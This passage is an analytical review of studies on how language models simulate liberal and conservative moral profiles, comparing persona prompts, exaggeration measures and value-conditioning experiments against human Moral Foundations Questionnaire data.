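The prompts also fixed the verdict in advance, so the experiment can't show whether a political identity changes which acts a model condemns. It does show that the identity changes the reasons the model gives.

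Larger models seemed to imitate the two sides more strongly. Among five OPT models, the correlation between size and the strength of the expected pattern was 0.69, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.98.

### Labels and biographies

Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, used the questionnaire itself. They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model with few built-in restrictions. The models answered the judgment items, which ask for agreement with moral statements, under three conditions:

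- **Default:** the prompt explained only how to answer.
- **Label:** the prompt asked for answers from the perspective of someone with a liberal or a conservative ideology, without emphasizing it.
- **Biography:** the model played one of 14 liberal or 14 conservative characters, with traits that Pew Research Center surveys associate with each side. One conservative is a 61-year-old Protestant with a struggling hardware store in Iowa. One liberal is a 27-year-old agnostic who founded a technology company in Singapore.

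The researchers pooled the four models and compared them with 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives from the 2009 research. The table shows how far the models' averages were above or below the matching human group's, calculated from the differences that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues report. The last row applies the moral gap formula to each column.

| | Liberal label | Conservative label | Liberal biography | Conservative biography |
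|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.22 | +0.80 | +0.29 | +0.56 |
| Fairness | +0.09 | +0.63 | −0.07 | +0.29 |
| Loyalty | +0.20 | +0.80 | −0.16 | +1.13 |
| Authority | −0.29 | +0.44 | −0.54 | +1.38 |
| Purity | +0.03 | +0.49 | −0.15 | +1.38 |
| Moral gap | +0.18 | +0.14 | +0.40 | −0.88 |

When models were given only the label "liberal" or "conservative", they matched real liberals' answers much more closely than real conservatives' answers. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues conclude that the models failed entirely to match real conservatives.

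That seems too harsh, because all five conservative errors are in the same direction and fairly similar in size. Models told to answer as a conservative agreed more than real conservatives did with every kind of moral statement. The moral gap cancels out this extra agreement, and on that measure the conservative error (0.14) is no larger than the liberal one (0.18). The liberal gap exceeds the conservative gap by 1.37 points in the models and 1.33 points in people. A one-word label therefore reproduced the political divide almost exactly on this measure, and the main mistake was that the "conservative" models agreed too readily with moral statements in general.

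The biographies distorted the scores much more. The conservative characters scored 1.38 points above real conservatives on both purity and authority, with a Cohen's d of 2.30 and 2.64 respectively. Both values are large partly because the scores varied little, with standard deviations of about 0.6 and 0.5. Loyalty scores differed from those of real conservatives by 1.13 points, but they varied more, so d was only 0.89. Liberal and conservative characters differed in moral gap by 2.60 points, about twice the human difference.

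Smith-Vaniz and colleagues suggest that the models amplify cultural stereotypes of conservatives. This is likely, but the biographies probably contributed, since some of them state values as well as demographic facts. For example, the hardware store owner's Protestant values "emphasize hard work and family responsibility". A model that endorses obedience and chastity because of this description is stereotyping, but also responding to moral content the researchers supplied.

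### Why the default answers looked conservative

The models' default answers resembled those they gave when told to answer as a conservative. The two sets differed significantly only on fairness, which scored 0.34 points lower under the conservative instruction. Telling the models to answer as a liberal lowered authority by 1.59 points and purity by 1.67. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues see this as a sign that the models' basic ideological reasoning is somewhat similar to their conception of conservatism.

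A simpler explanation is that the models tend to agree with items in general, which flattens a profile. By default, they scored higher than both human groups on all five foundations. But they still resemble conservatives on the moral gap, which cancels out uniform agreement. Their default gap was 0.25 points above that of real conservatives and 1.08 below that of real liberals. Most other recent models show liberal profiles, and because the study pooled its four models, it is hard to tell which of them produced the different result. The study also used small or older models, which tend to distinguish less sharply between items.

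### Two problems with the human comparison

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe scoring answers from 1 to 6, as in the human data, but their final prompt uses a 0 to 5 scale. They don't say how they reconciled the two. If they compared the numbers directly, every model score would be one point too low, and correcting this would put the conservative characters about 2.4 points above human conservatives on authority and purity.

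This would probably be impossible, because conservatives in the 2011 data averaged about 2.8 on both foundations on the 0-to-5 scale, which would put the characters' scores at about 5.2, above the maximum. So the researchers probably did convert the scores. Either way, a uniform shift wouldn't change the moral gaps or the comparisons between prompts.

A bigger concern is that the human averages seem to be scores on the relevance items, while the models answered the judgment items. The reported differences imply that real conservatives scored only 0.29 points above liberals on loyalty, compared with 0.82 on authority and 1.04 on purity. In the 2009 research, loyalty had the weakest link to conservatism of these three foundations on the relevance items, but the strongest on the judgment items. If the human averages are relevance scores, some of the apparent difference between models and people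 comes from comparing different halves of the questionnaire, and the near-perfect match in the size of the political divide is partly luck. The contrast between labels and biographies doesn't depend on the human data.

### Open models and unstable conservatives

Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, gave open-weight models short personas such as "a politically and ethically Conservative". The paper describes 12 models, each of which answered the MFQ 50 times without a persona and 50 times with each of the liberal, moderate and conservative personas. It reports run-to-run variance for seven of them.

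On average, that variance was 0.150 without a persona, 0.184 for liberals, 0.237 for conservatives and 0.372 for moderates. Münker suggests that "moderate" is a more ambiguous word than the other two. But the moderate average is high mostly because of one model, Qwen 72B, which had a variance of 1.122 as a moderate. Without it, the moderate average falls to 0.25, about the same as the conservative one. In eight of the 21 combinations of model and persona, answers varied less than they did without a persona.

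Münker concludes that the models represent ideologies inconsistently. But the overall average variance of 0.236 corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a point per question, which is modest on a six-point scale. As Münker acknowledges, people with the same ideology also give different answers, so low variance isn't necessarily more human-like.

The match with human averages is a clearer failure. Münker measured it by the mean squared distance:

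distance = average over the five foundations of (model's score − human group's score)²

The average distance was 0.665 between liberal personas and real liberals, and 0.972 between conservative personas and real conservatives. Real liberals and conservatives are 0.89 apart on the same measure in the 2011 averages, so the conservative personas were about as far from real conservatives as real liberals are. This comparison is rough because Münker's human data include other samples, one of them South Korean. Abdulhai and colleagues had seen something similar in DaVinci2, whose moral profile moved away from that of real conservatives when they told it to be conservative.

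Münker's prompt listed answers from 0 to 5 but then told the model to respond only with a number from 1 to 5. This could have raised the lowest scores, mostly for liberals, who score lowest on purity and authority. It therefore doesn't explain why the conservative match was worse.

Münker interprets the smaller distance for liberals as a left-leaning bias. Squared distances can't show this, because conservative personas could be equally far from real conservatives by being too liberal or too extreme.

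### A formula for exaggeration

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, measured exaggeration directly, for both moral scores and political positions. They asked models where Republicans or Democrats stand, rather than asking them to answer as party members. The questions were the MFQ items and ten questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters. Nine of the ANES questions concern issues such as abortion, health insurance and defence spending, and the tenth is the scale from liberal to conservative.

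The formula for exaggeration compares a model's prediction with the real averages of both groups:

predicted average = (1 + γ) × group's real average − γ × other group's real average

This is the same as:

predicted average = group's real average + γ × (group's real average − other group's real average)

If γ is zero, the prediction is accurate. A positive γ means the model places the group further from its opponents than it really is, and a negative γ means it places the group closer. When a model exaggerates both groups by the same γ, the predicted difference is (1 + 2γ) times the real one.

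In the 2011 data, the authority averages are 2.81 for conservatives and 1.88 for liberals, a real difference of 0.93. If γ is 0.5 for both groups, the predicted averages are 2.81 + 0.5 × 0.93 = 3.275 for conservatives and 1.88 − 0.5 × 0.93 = 1.415 for liberals. The difference doubles to 1.86, even though each prediction is off by less than half a point.

The formula also fits the biographies in the earlier study by Smith-Vaniz and colleagues. Applied to the moral gap, it gives a γ of about 0.66 for the conservative characters and 0.30 for the liberal ones. When the models are given only a political label, γ is about −0.10 for conservatives and 0.13 for liberals.

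The next table shows the average γ that Jeoung and colleagues found when models described Republicans. The last row is for people who answered the same ANES questions about the party.

| | ANES questions | MFQ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| People | 0.44 | not measured |

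All six models exaggerated Republican positions on the ANES questions more than people did. The health insurance question, for instance, uses a scale from 1 (a government plan) to 7 (private insurance). Republicans averaged 4.9 and Democrats 3.1, a difference of 1.8 points. People who placed the two parties put them 2.25 points apart, while GPT-3.5 put them 4.6 points apart (6.9 and 2.3).

The averages in the table are sensitive to questions on which the parties barely differ. On women's equality, Republicans averaged 2.83 and Democrats 2.56. Llama 2 put Republicans at 4, which is only 1.2 points too high, but dividing that error by the small real difference between the parties gives a γ of more than 4. Medians are less affected by such questions. Across the ten questions, the median γ is about 0.73 for GPT-4 and 0.12 for people, so GPT-4 still exaggerates much more than people do.

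Two features of the human data may inflate the models' scores. The questions are about a party, but the real averages come from ordinary voters who identify with it, and a party's platform can be more extreme than its voters. Comparing the models with people partly addresses this, because the people answered the same question about the parties. The ANES data also cover several decades, including years when the parties were closer together, so a model that accurately described today's parties would seem to exaggerate.

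### Exaggerated positions without exaggerated values

Five of the six models exaggerated Republicans' political positions more than their moral scores. GPT-3.5 had a γ of 1.66 for positions and 0.27 for moral scores. Llama 2 exaggerated positions but got the moral scores nearly right on average.

If the models worked out a party's positions from its values, we would expect an exaggerated position to come with an exaggerated value. The results fit better with the models having learned Republicans' views on health insurance separately from their views on loyalty. This is weak evidence, because the two human samples come from different people and mostly from different periods. The MFQ averages also come from only 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats.

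The moral exaggeration also varied between foundations. GPT-4 overstated how much more Republicans value the binding foundations (γ = 2.14 for loyalty, 1.25 for authority and 0.48 for purity) and understated how much less they value the individualizing ones (γ = −0.44 for care and −0.49 for fairness).

Jeoung and colleagues explain exaggeration by the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a group by the traits that distinguish it most from another group. They measure how distinctive an answer is by a ratio:

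representativeness = share of Republicans who give the answer / share of Democrats who give it

On defence spending, the most distinctive Republican answer was 6 on the seven-point scale, which Republicans gave 2.36 times as often as Democrats, but the most common Republican answer was 4. GPT-3.5 overestimated the Republican average by 2.01 points. On the scale from liberal to conservative, where the most distinctive answer was also the most common, the largest error by any of the four models was 0.89. Two questions can't establish that models give too much weight to a group's distinctive answers, but if they do, it would explain how a model's picture of a group can exaggerate real differences.

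Changing the prompt can also reduce the caricature. In four of the six models, warning the model about the heuristic, asking for reasons, and asking it to revise its answer each reduced a related index of stereotyping on both questionnaires. A persona's moral scores therefore depend on how carefully the prompt makes the model answer, as well as on what the model has learned about the group.

### Politics as one trait among several

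A model given only a political label has to fill in the person's other traits. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead used 500 personas that randomly combined age, gender, country, social class, personality and one of four ideologies: libertarian left, libertarian right, authoritarian left and authoritarian right. Because the combinations were random, conservative personas weren't also older, more rural or more religious, as they were in the biographies based on Pew data.

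Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played left-wing and right-wing personas and rated whether the narrator or the other party was more to blame in 131 everyday disputes. Liu and colleagues also scored the positions on each moral foundation. Right-wing personas put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, while left-wing personas put more on care and fairness. Ideology and personality had the strongest and most consistent effects, and social class mattered little.

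Political identity thus changes a model's moral judgments even when the rest of the persona is random. Similarly, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that a user's stated ideology shifted models' political answers far more than the user's race, gender, age or education did.

The labels make the result for authority less informative, though. A model playing someone from the "authoritarian right" could give authority more weight with almost no information about conservatives. Liu and colleagues also didn't use the MFQ. The disputes in their study were about relationships, so there are no positions on political issues to compare with the moral scores.

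### Spanish politics from a moral profile

In the studies so far, researchers assigned the model a political position and recorded its moral answers. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, November 2026) includes a step that does the reverse. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, 350 personas, each with a short biography and a full set of MFQ-2 answers. They then asked the model, answering as each persona, for its position in Spanish politics on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right).

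The table shows the rank correlations between the moral scores and that placement, next to the pooled human correlations from Castilla-Estévez. The human figures come from older questionnaires with a single fairness scale.

| Foundation | 350 personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.87 | −0.15 |
| Equality | −0.67 | −0.24 (fairness) |
| Proportionality | 0.67 | not measured |
| Loyalty | 0.43 | 0.28 |
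| Authority | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Purity | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Every correlation has the expected sign, and Yeste and colleagues point out that the signs match those in human samples from 19 countries. But the foundations rank very differently by strength of correlation than they do in the pooled human data. Care has the weakest correlation with politics in people but by far the strongest in the personas.

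This is partly because the researchers chose profiles that were high, middling or low on values relevant to four political topics. That produced far more extreme combinations than a random sample of people would contain, and extreme scores raise correlations. The next table gives the average scores, from 1 to 5, for five of these profiles, and the percentage of personas that placed themselves on the left, in the centre and on the right.

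| Profile | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Left / centre / right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | 5.00 | 4.70 | 2.32 | 2.93 | 2.99 | 2.92 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Merit | 1.17 | 1.20 | 4.79 | 2.71 | 3.47 | 2.43 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Open immigration | 4.86 | 3.01 | 3.49 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 2.27 | 88 / 12 / 0 |
| Restricted immigration | 1.77 | 1.91 | 4.25 | 4.67 | 4.79 | 3.17 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
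| Strict on corruption | 4.14 | 4.09 | 4.57 | 3.42 | 4.53 | 3.57 | 36 / 30 / 34 |

The first two profiles have almost the same average on the binding foundations (2.95 and 2.87), yet all the personas in one chose the left and all those in the other chose the right. This difference must have come mostly from care, equality and proportionality, along with anything political in the biographies. Because these three scores move together across the profiles, the correlations can't show which of them mattered. The anti-corruption profile scores high on nearly every foundation, and its personas split almost evenly.

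Some of the emphasis on care and equality may be realistic. The question used the labels "left" and "right," which may bring to mind economic issues, where care and fairness matter more. But complete agreement among 50 personas is not realistic, because real people with similar moral scores often disagree about politics.

The same personas also judged posts by Spanish party leaders. The study varied the name attached to each post and did not show the personas their own left-right placement. Attributing a post to Santiago Abascal, leader of the radical-right party Vox, reduced support by 0.29 among left-wing personas and 0.07 among right-wing ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. These figures cover all the personas in the study, including 441 built from cultural values instead of moral foundations. So a persona's values affected the model's answers beyond the persona's left-right self-placement.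 However, the experiment measured reactions to a politician's name, not the personas' own positions on issues.

### Matching averages is not enough

Even if a model's simulated liberals and conservatives matched the real groups' average moral scores and average positions on every issue, this wouldn't show that the model links values and positions as people do. A survey of real conservatives can check whether those who value authority more also take more conservative positions, but group averages contain no information about this.

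Covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together, splits into two parts:

overall covariance = average covariance within groups + covariance between the group averages

Matching the averages fixes only the second part. An invented example shows how misleading the overall correlation can be. It has equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, with average moral gaps of 2.19 and 0.55. Their average answers to an issue question are 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers are more conservative. All three rows of the table have these averages and differ only within the groups.

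| | Spread within groups (moral gap, issue) | Correlation within groups | Overall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.8, 1.5 | −0.30 | −0.57 |
| Personas with human spread | 0.8, 1.5 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Personas with little spread | 0.2, 0.3 | 0 | −0.93 |

In the last row, a persona's values don't help predict its position once we know its label. The overall correlation between values and position is still much stronger than in people, because personas with the same label differ little. A researcher who pooled liberal and conservative personas could easily mistake this for an unusually strong effect of values.

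The low spread in the last row is realistic. When Jeoung and colleagues asked Llama 2 about each party 20 times, it gave the same answer every time for 19 of the 20 combinations of party and ANES question. Real Republicans, by contrast, had a standard deviation of 1.9 on the health insurance question.

Yeste and colleagues cite earlier research in which synthetic survey samples reproduced human averages but not how opinions vary together. This matters especially for moral foundations because they add to political labels by helping predict differences among people who share a label, as they did among Democrats choosing between Obama and Clinton.

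None of the persona studies discussed here gave the same personas both the MFQ and a set of issue questions and then compared the correlations with human ones. Jeoung and colleagues came closest, but they asked about only two parties, and any two measures that differ between two parties will correlate perfectly across them. Their human moral scores and issue positions also came from different people, so they had no human correlation to compare with. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues had moral scores for 28 characters but no issue positions. Yeste and colleagues supplied the moral scores themselves and asked for a general left-right placement instead of issue positions.

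A suitable test would use many characters who share a political label but lead different lives. Each character would answer the MFQ and the issue questions in separate conversations, so that the model couldn't match its later answers to its earlier ones. Researchers would then calculate the correlations within each label and compare them with those from a survey in which the same people answered both sets of questions. If the correlations vanished within labels, the label would explain the match between moral scores and positions. If they remained, researchers would next change each character's values and keep everything else the same. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, a 2026 paper, notes that studies had documented links between morals and politics in models but had not systematically tested whether one drives the other.

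## Models told which moral values to hold, then asked about politics

In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Chenchen Yuan and colleagues reversed the usual persona study by giving 12 models a set of moral answers and then asking them about politics. The models' political answers shifted in the directions that human surveys would suggest, often by a large amount. This is the most direct behavioural test so far of whether values can change a model's politics. Its main weakness is that the models may have used the moral answers to guess what sort of person they were supposed to be.

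### How the experiment worked

Yuan and colleagues tested nine open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, and three OpenAI models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. For each moral foundation, the prompt listed the six MFQ items with an answer to each. The answers were all "relevant" or "agree" in the endorsement version and all "not relevant" or "disagree" in the rejection version. The model then chose one of the four usual answers to a Political Compass Test statement and gave a one-sentence reason. The researchers repeated this for all 62 statements.

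They used three main framings:

- **First person:** the prompt presented the moral answers as the model's own and asked for its opinion.
- **Third person:** the answers belonged to someone else, and the model predicted that person's choice.
- **Candidate-voter:** the model was a political strategist choosing the position most likely to appeal to a voter who had given those answers.

In a further condition, the prompt left out the questionnaire and simply told the model that it strongly endorsed or rejected a named value.

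Each axis of the Political Compass Test runs from −10 to 10. Positive numbers mean right-wing on the economic axis and authoritarian on the social axis. The main measure is the mean shift, calculated separately for each axis:

mean shift = average over the 12 models of (score when endorsing − score when rejecting)

A mean can hide disagreement, so the researchers also measured whether the models moved in the same direction. They treated each model's shift as an arrow on the two axes and rescaled every arrow to a length of 1:

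agreement in direction = length of the average of the 12 rescaled arrows

The result is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. Two arrows at right angles give 0.71.

### First-person results

The table shows the results when the prompt presented the moral answers as the model's own.

| Foundation | Economic shift | Social shift | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
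| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 | 0.57 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 1.81 | 5.36 | 0.63 |
| Authority | 2.90 | 6.80 | 0.87 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 4.83 | 0.58 |

All ten shifts went in the direction that the human pattern predicts. Endorsing care or fairness moved the models left and towards social libertarianism, and endorsing a binding foundation (loyalty, authority or purity) moved them right and towards authoritarianism.

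The foundations' relative effects on the two axes also match what Kivikangas and colleagues found in people. The binding foundations affected the social axis two to eight times as much as the economic one, while care and fairness affected the economic axis more.

The effect was most consistent for authority. When told to endorse it, 11 of the 12 models became more authoritarian, and the other didn't move on the social axis. Results for the other moral foundations were less consistent. At least three models did not become more libertarian when told to endorse care, and no more than seven moved to the economic right when told to endorse purity.

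The low agreement on care matters less than it seems to, because the measure counts a model that barely moves as much as one that moves 12 points. The individual care shifts average 7.9 points in length, and averaging them with their directions included gives a shift of 6.8 points. These lengths could not be so close if the models with large shifts had moved in very different directions, so the models that moved in other directions must mostly have been ones that barely moved.

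Four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, agreed almost perfectly on care and fairness (0.99 for both). They also moved further than the 12 models did on average, with a mean economic shift of −11.84 for fairness.

### Endorsing and rejecting every item

The shifts compare endorsement with rejection, so they don't show how far either instruction moved a model from its default answers. The average positions give only a rough idea. Models told to endorse care averaged −4.80 on the economic axis and −4.00 on the social axis, while models told to reject authority averaged −4.06 and −4.50. Both positions are in the left-libertarian quadrant, where most models' default answers fall.

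Models told to reject care scored near the centre (0.96 and −0.34), while those told to endorse authority stayed slightly left of centre on economics but became moderately authoritarian (−1.16 and 2.31). So the large care shift probably comes mostly from the instruction to reject care, and the authority shift mostly from the instruction to endorse authority.

Rejecting care in this experiment means giving answers that almost nobody gives. The imagined respondent considers cruelty irrelevant to right and wrong and doesn't think hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person could do. In the 2011 data, real liberals and conservatives differ on care by only 9% of the full range, whereas the experiment compares its two ends.

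A rough correction is to multiply each shift by the share of the score range that separates real liberals from real conservatives. The last two columns show how far this method predicts a model would move to the right and towards authoritarianism if its score on a given foundation changed from the liberal average to the conservative one. The method assumes that a model's politics change in proportion to its moral score, which nobody has tested.

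| Foundation | Human difference, 0–5 scale | Share of range | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.45 | 9% | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 12% | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Loyalty | 0.97 | 19% | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| Authority | 0.93 | 19% | 0.54 | 1.26 |
| Purity | 1.44 | 29% | 0.18 | 1.39 |

On this estimate, differences of the size found in people produce shifts of about half a point to one and a half points. Purity now has the largest effect and care the smallest, whereas purity had the smallest overall effect in the experiment. The new order is much closer to that of the human correlations, though largely because the correction uses human differences. The experiment may therefore have seemed to emphasize care and fairness because it used such an extreme contrast, rather than because the models depart from the human pattern.

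The prompts also specified only one foundation at a time and left the other four open. In people, scores on the three binding foundations (authority, loyalty and purity) tend to rise and fall together. A model that has learned this pattern could answer as someone who also values loyalty and purity when the prompt says only to endorse every authority item. The shift attributed to authority would then include the effects of all three.

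### Larger shifts when the model predicts someone else

The framing changed the size of the effects. The next table gives the average length of the models' shifts, combining both axes.

| Foundation | First person | Third person | Candidate-voter | Named value only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 7.92 | 8.59 | 10.96 | 9.64 |
| Fairness | 8.62 | 8.65 | 11.65 | 8.87 |
| Loyalty | 6.16 | 7.28 | 9.04 | 8.98 |
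| Authority | 7.61 | 8.55 | 10.15 | 9.89 |
| Purity | 5.52 | 5.99 | 7.39 | 7.50 |

Averaged over the five foundations, shifts were 9% larger in the third person than in the first and 37% larger when the model was a strategist. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the third-person prompt loosens constraints that otherwise moderate the model's answers. They describe the candidate-voter results as showing a stronger, possibly exaggerated link between morals and politics. The link is stronger partly because the strategists chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" more often.

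The similarity between the first-person and third-person results is probably more informative than the difference. A model can predict a stranger's politics using only information about which views tend to go together in people. If its answers are nearly the same when the prompt presents the values as the model's own, it may be using the same information in both cases. The first-person prompt is also a kind of role-play, since the researchers wrote the answers it attributes to the model.

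A defender of the value-driven explanation can reply that the two framings should produce the same answers, because anyone who reasons correctly from a set of values will reach the same conclusions whether the values are their own or someone else's. The framing results fit the learned-association explanation without further assumptions, but they don't settle which explanation is right.

### What the comparison with people covers

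Yuan and colleagues also compared the models with people on utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much overall well-being they produce, and deontology, which judges them by rules and duties. They did not do this for any of the five moral foundations. They conditioned the models on the two theories using dilemmas based on historical events. In one, a crew member on an overcrowded lifeboat in 1841 must decide whether to throw ten people overboard to save the rest.

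The researchers recruited 100 British and American participants online, who answered the same dilemmas and the 62 political statements. They counted people as endorsing utilitarianism if they chose the utilitarian answer more than half the time, and as rejecting it otherwise. They grouped people the same way for deontology and kept 30 in each group. The table gives the differences between the two groups' average positions, next to the models' first-person shifts.

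| | People, economic | People, social | Models, economic | Models, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.77 | 1.86 | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| Deontology | −1.34 | −1.52 | −1.49 | −0.68 |

All four shifts in the models have the same sign as the human differences, but their sizes differ. The models' economic shift for utilitarianism is three times the human difference, and their social shift for deontology is less than half the human one. The human figures are also imprecise. If people's scores have a standard deviation of about 3 points on each axis, a difference between two groups of 30 has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.5 points. On that assumption, the human economic difference for utilitarianism could easily be zero.

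Four small differences are too little evidence for the paper's conclusion that the models reflect "a stable mapping from moral profiles to political positions". The two columns also measure different things, because the human figures compare people who already held different views, while the model figures show what happened after researchers changed the moral answers.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, offer a closer human parallel because they tried to change people's moral views. In their second experiment, 274 Americans worked through 20 dilemmas. Some discussed each dilemma with a chatbot that argued from utilitarian principles, others with one that argued from deontological principles, and a control group had no chatbot. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies.

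The utilitarian chatbot made people more utilitarian than the control group (d = 0.67), but this had no significant indirect effect on support for any of the policies. The deontological chatbot made people more deontological (d = 0.77), and this lowered support for almost all of the policies. These included some that tend to appeal to the left, such as abortion rights and gun restrictions, and some that tend to appeal to the right, such as more government surveillance and a wider range of methods for interrogating terrorists. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this drop in support, reasoning that people who focus on moral rules are reluctant to approve any new policy that might break one.

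So people didn't move left or right in any simple way when their moral views changed. Unlike the experiment on models, this one didn't use items from the Political Compass Test, and people's moral views changed far less than in a switch from rejecting every moral item to endorsing every one. The link between moral scores and policy support within the experiment is also correlational. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that making people more utilitarian moves them towards the authoritarian right, as it did the models.

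### An earlier test against real opinions

In *From Values to Opinions* (2023), Kang, Park and colleagues gave models values and compared their political answers with those of real people. They used Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which describes people by ten broad goals such as security, power and tradition. Yuan and colleagues later assessed the political ideology of models explicitly told which moral values to hold. They believe they were the first to do so, which is true only in a narrow sense given the earlier study.

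Kang and colleagues took value profiles from 54,763 respondents to the European Social Survey and averaged them within 100 clusters of similar people and 28 national groups. They trained a separate copy of Llama 7B on each of the 128 resulting profiles to produce arguments its group would make and to state how closely it resembled people with particular values. Each model then answered other questions from the survey, including 34 on politics, and the researchers compared its answers with those of the group it was trained on.

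The Llama models trained on values had an average squared error of 0.139 on the political questions (0 is perfect). This was about half the error of the same model when it received the value profile only in its prompt (0.281). ChatGPT had a lower error with a prompt alone (0.106), though it tended to avoid opinion questions.

None of these results is good in absolute terms. The researchers rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1, so a squared error of 0.139 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.37. If a group's average answers lie between 0.2 and 0.8, always guessing 0.5 would give a squared error of at most 0.09. The values clearly influenced the models' political answers, but the models didn't accurately predict what people with those values think.

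### Values or an inferred political type?

In one sense the causal claim in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* is secure. The endorsement and rejection prompts differ only in the moral answers, so those answers caused the shifts. The dispute is about how they did so. There are at least two possible routes:

moral answers → issue stances

moral answers → inferred political type → issue stances

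On the second route, the model associates support for chastity and obedience with conservatives and answers as a conservative would, without inferring what either value implies for any issue.

Research on fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a small set of examples, suggests that models can make this kind of inference from very little data. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham (not the Graham of the 2009 and 2011 papers), Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 questions and answers about economics, written in dry academic prose with either a left-wing or a right-wing slant. The models shifted in the matching direction on unrelated topics such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Training on musical taste, with answers favouring either country music or genres such as indie and hip-hop, had a similar effect.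 Some models trained on right-leaning data also chose right over left and clockwise over anticlockwise when asked about physical directions.

The preference for turning right at a fork presumably came from the political meaning of the word "right", since no moral argument connects a tax policy to that preference. The researchers think the models inferred a hidden identity from the training examples and applied it elsewhere, but they base this on reading the outputs and did not test it.

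Two results limit how much this supports the objection. When the researchers put five of the economics examples in a prompt instead of training on them, political positions on other topics shifted in the same direction, but much less than after training. With the right-wing examples, positions on most topics hardly shifted. Yuan and colleagues used only prompts and still got large shifts, so their models may have responded to more than a weak political cue.

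Models also don't infer a political type from every cultural marker. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to favour teams from coastal American states and another to favour teams from the South. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers changed, but in similar ways and with no clear lean. For example, both supported gun rights and abortion more than the original model did. They sometimes gave incoherent explanations, so the training may have made their answers noisier instead of giving them new views.

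The two tests have some similar statements, but this can't be the main explanation for the social shifts. The authority item about the roles of men and women resembles a statement in the Political Compass Test that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers. The purity items praise chastity, and the political test asks whether sex outside marriage is usually immoral. A model that merely keeps its answers consistent will move on these statements. But the models moved at least as far when the prompt named the value without listing any items. In that condition, endorsing a binding foundation shifted the social score by 7.2 to 9.1 points.

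The one-sentence reasons don't show which route the models took either. GPT-4o rated how much a sample of these reasons relied on the assigned value, and the first-person averages for the five foundations ranged from 3.5 to 4.4 out of 5. But the prompt had asked for a reason consistent with that value, so a high rating mainly shows that the model followed the instruction. The model also had to state its opinion before its reason, and because a language model writes its answer in order, the stated reason can't have produced the opinion.

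A neutral condition, such as a list of answers about something other than morality, would also have helped. *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs* (D'Avenia and Basile, 2025) cites several studies in which irrelevant cues influenced the opinions models gave. Such cues are unlikely to explain the difference between the endorsement and rejection conditions, because both prompts contain the same questions. But without a neutral list, the shifts can't be compared with those that unrelated text would cause.

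### Why a simple left-right type isn't enough

The best evidence for the value-driven explanation is that different values moved the models in different directions. The shifts don't all lie along one line from the economic left and social libertarianism to the economic right and authoritarianism, as they would if the models had sorted every moral profile into "liberal" or "conservative". Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Schwartz's ten values, and the table shows the first-person shifts for six of them.

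| Value | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 6.22 | 5.38 |
| Conformity | 2.02 | 5.49 |
| Hedonism | 1.60 | 0.11 |
| Stimulation | 1.28 | −1.36 |
| Self-direction | 0.02 | −2.68 |
| Universalism | −4.20 | −3.76 |

Models told to value self-direction, meaning independent thought and choice, became more libertarian, but their average economic position did not move. Models told to value stimulation, meaning novelty and excitement, moved to the economic right and towards social libertarianism, a combination typical of neither liberals nor conservatives. Both shifts make sense given the values, but they were not very consistent across models, with agreement in direction of 0.46 for self-direction and 0.61 for stimulation.

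The purity results also match the value-driven explanation, which predicts a large effect on social positions and little on economic ones. Endorsing purity moved the models' average social score by 4.83 points in the first person and their economic score by only 0.61. In the third person the average economic shift was 0.03, although some models moved left and others moved right. Authority fits less well, because endorsing it moved the models 2.90 points to the economic right even though deference has no obvious bearing on taxes.

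The models may have inferred finer types, such as a religious traditionalist or a free-spirited libertarian. But that possibility weakens the objection, because the more closely an inferred type follows the particular values in the prompt, the less using that type differs from working out what those values imply.

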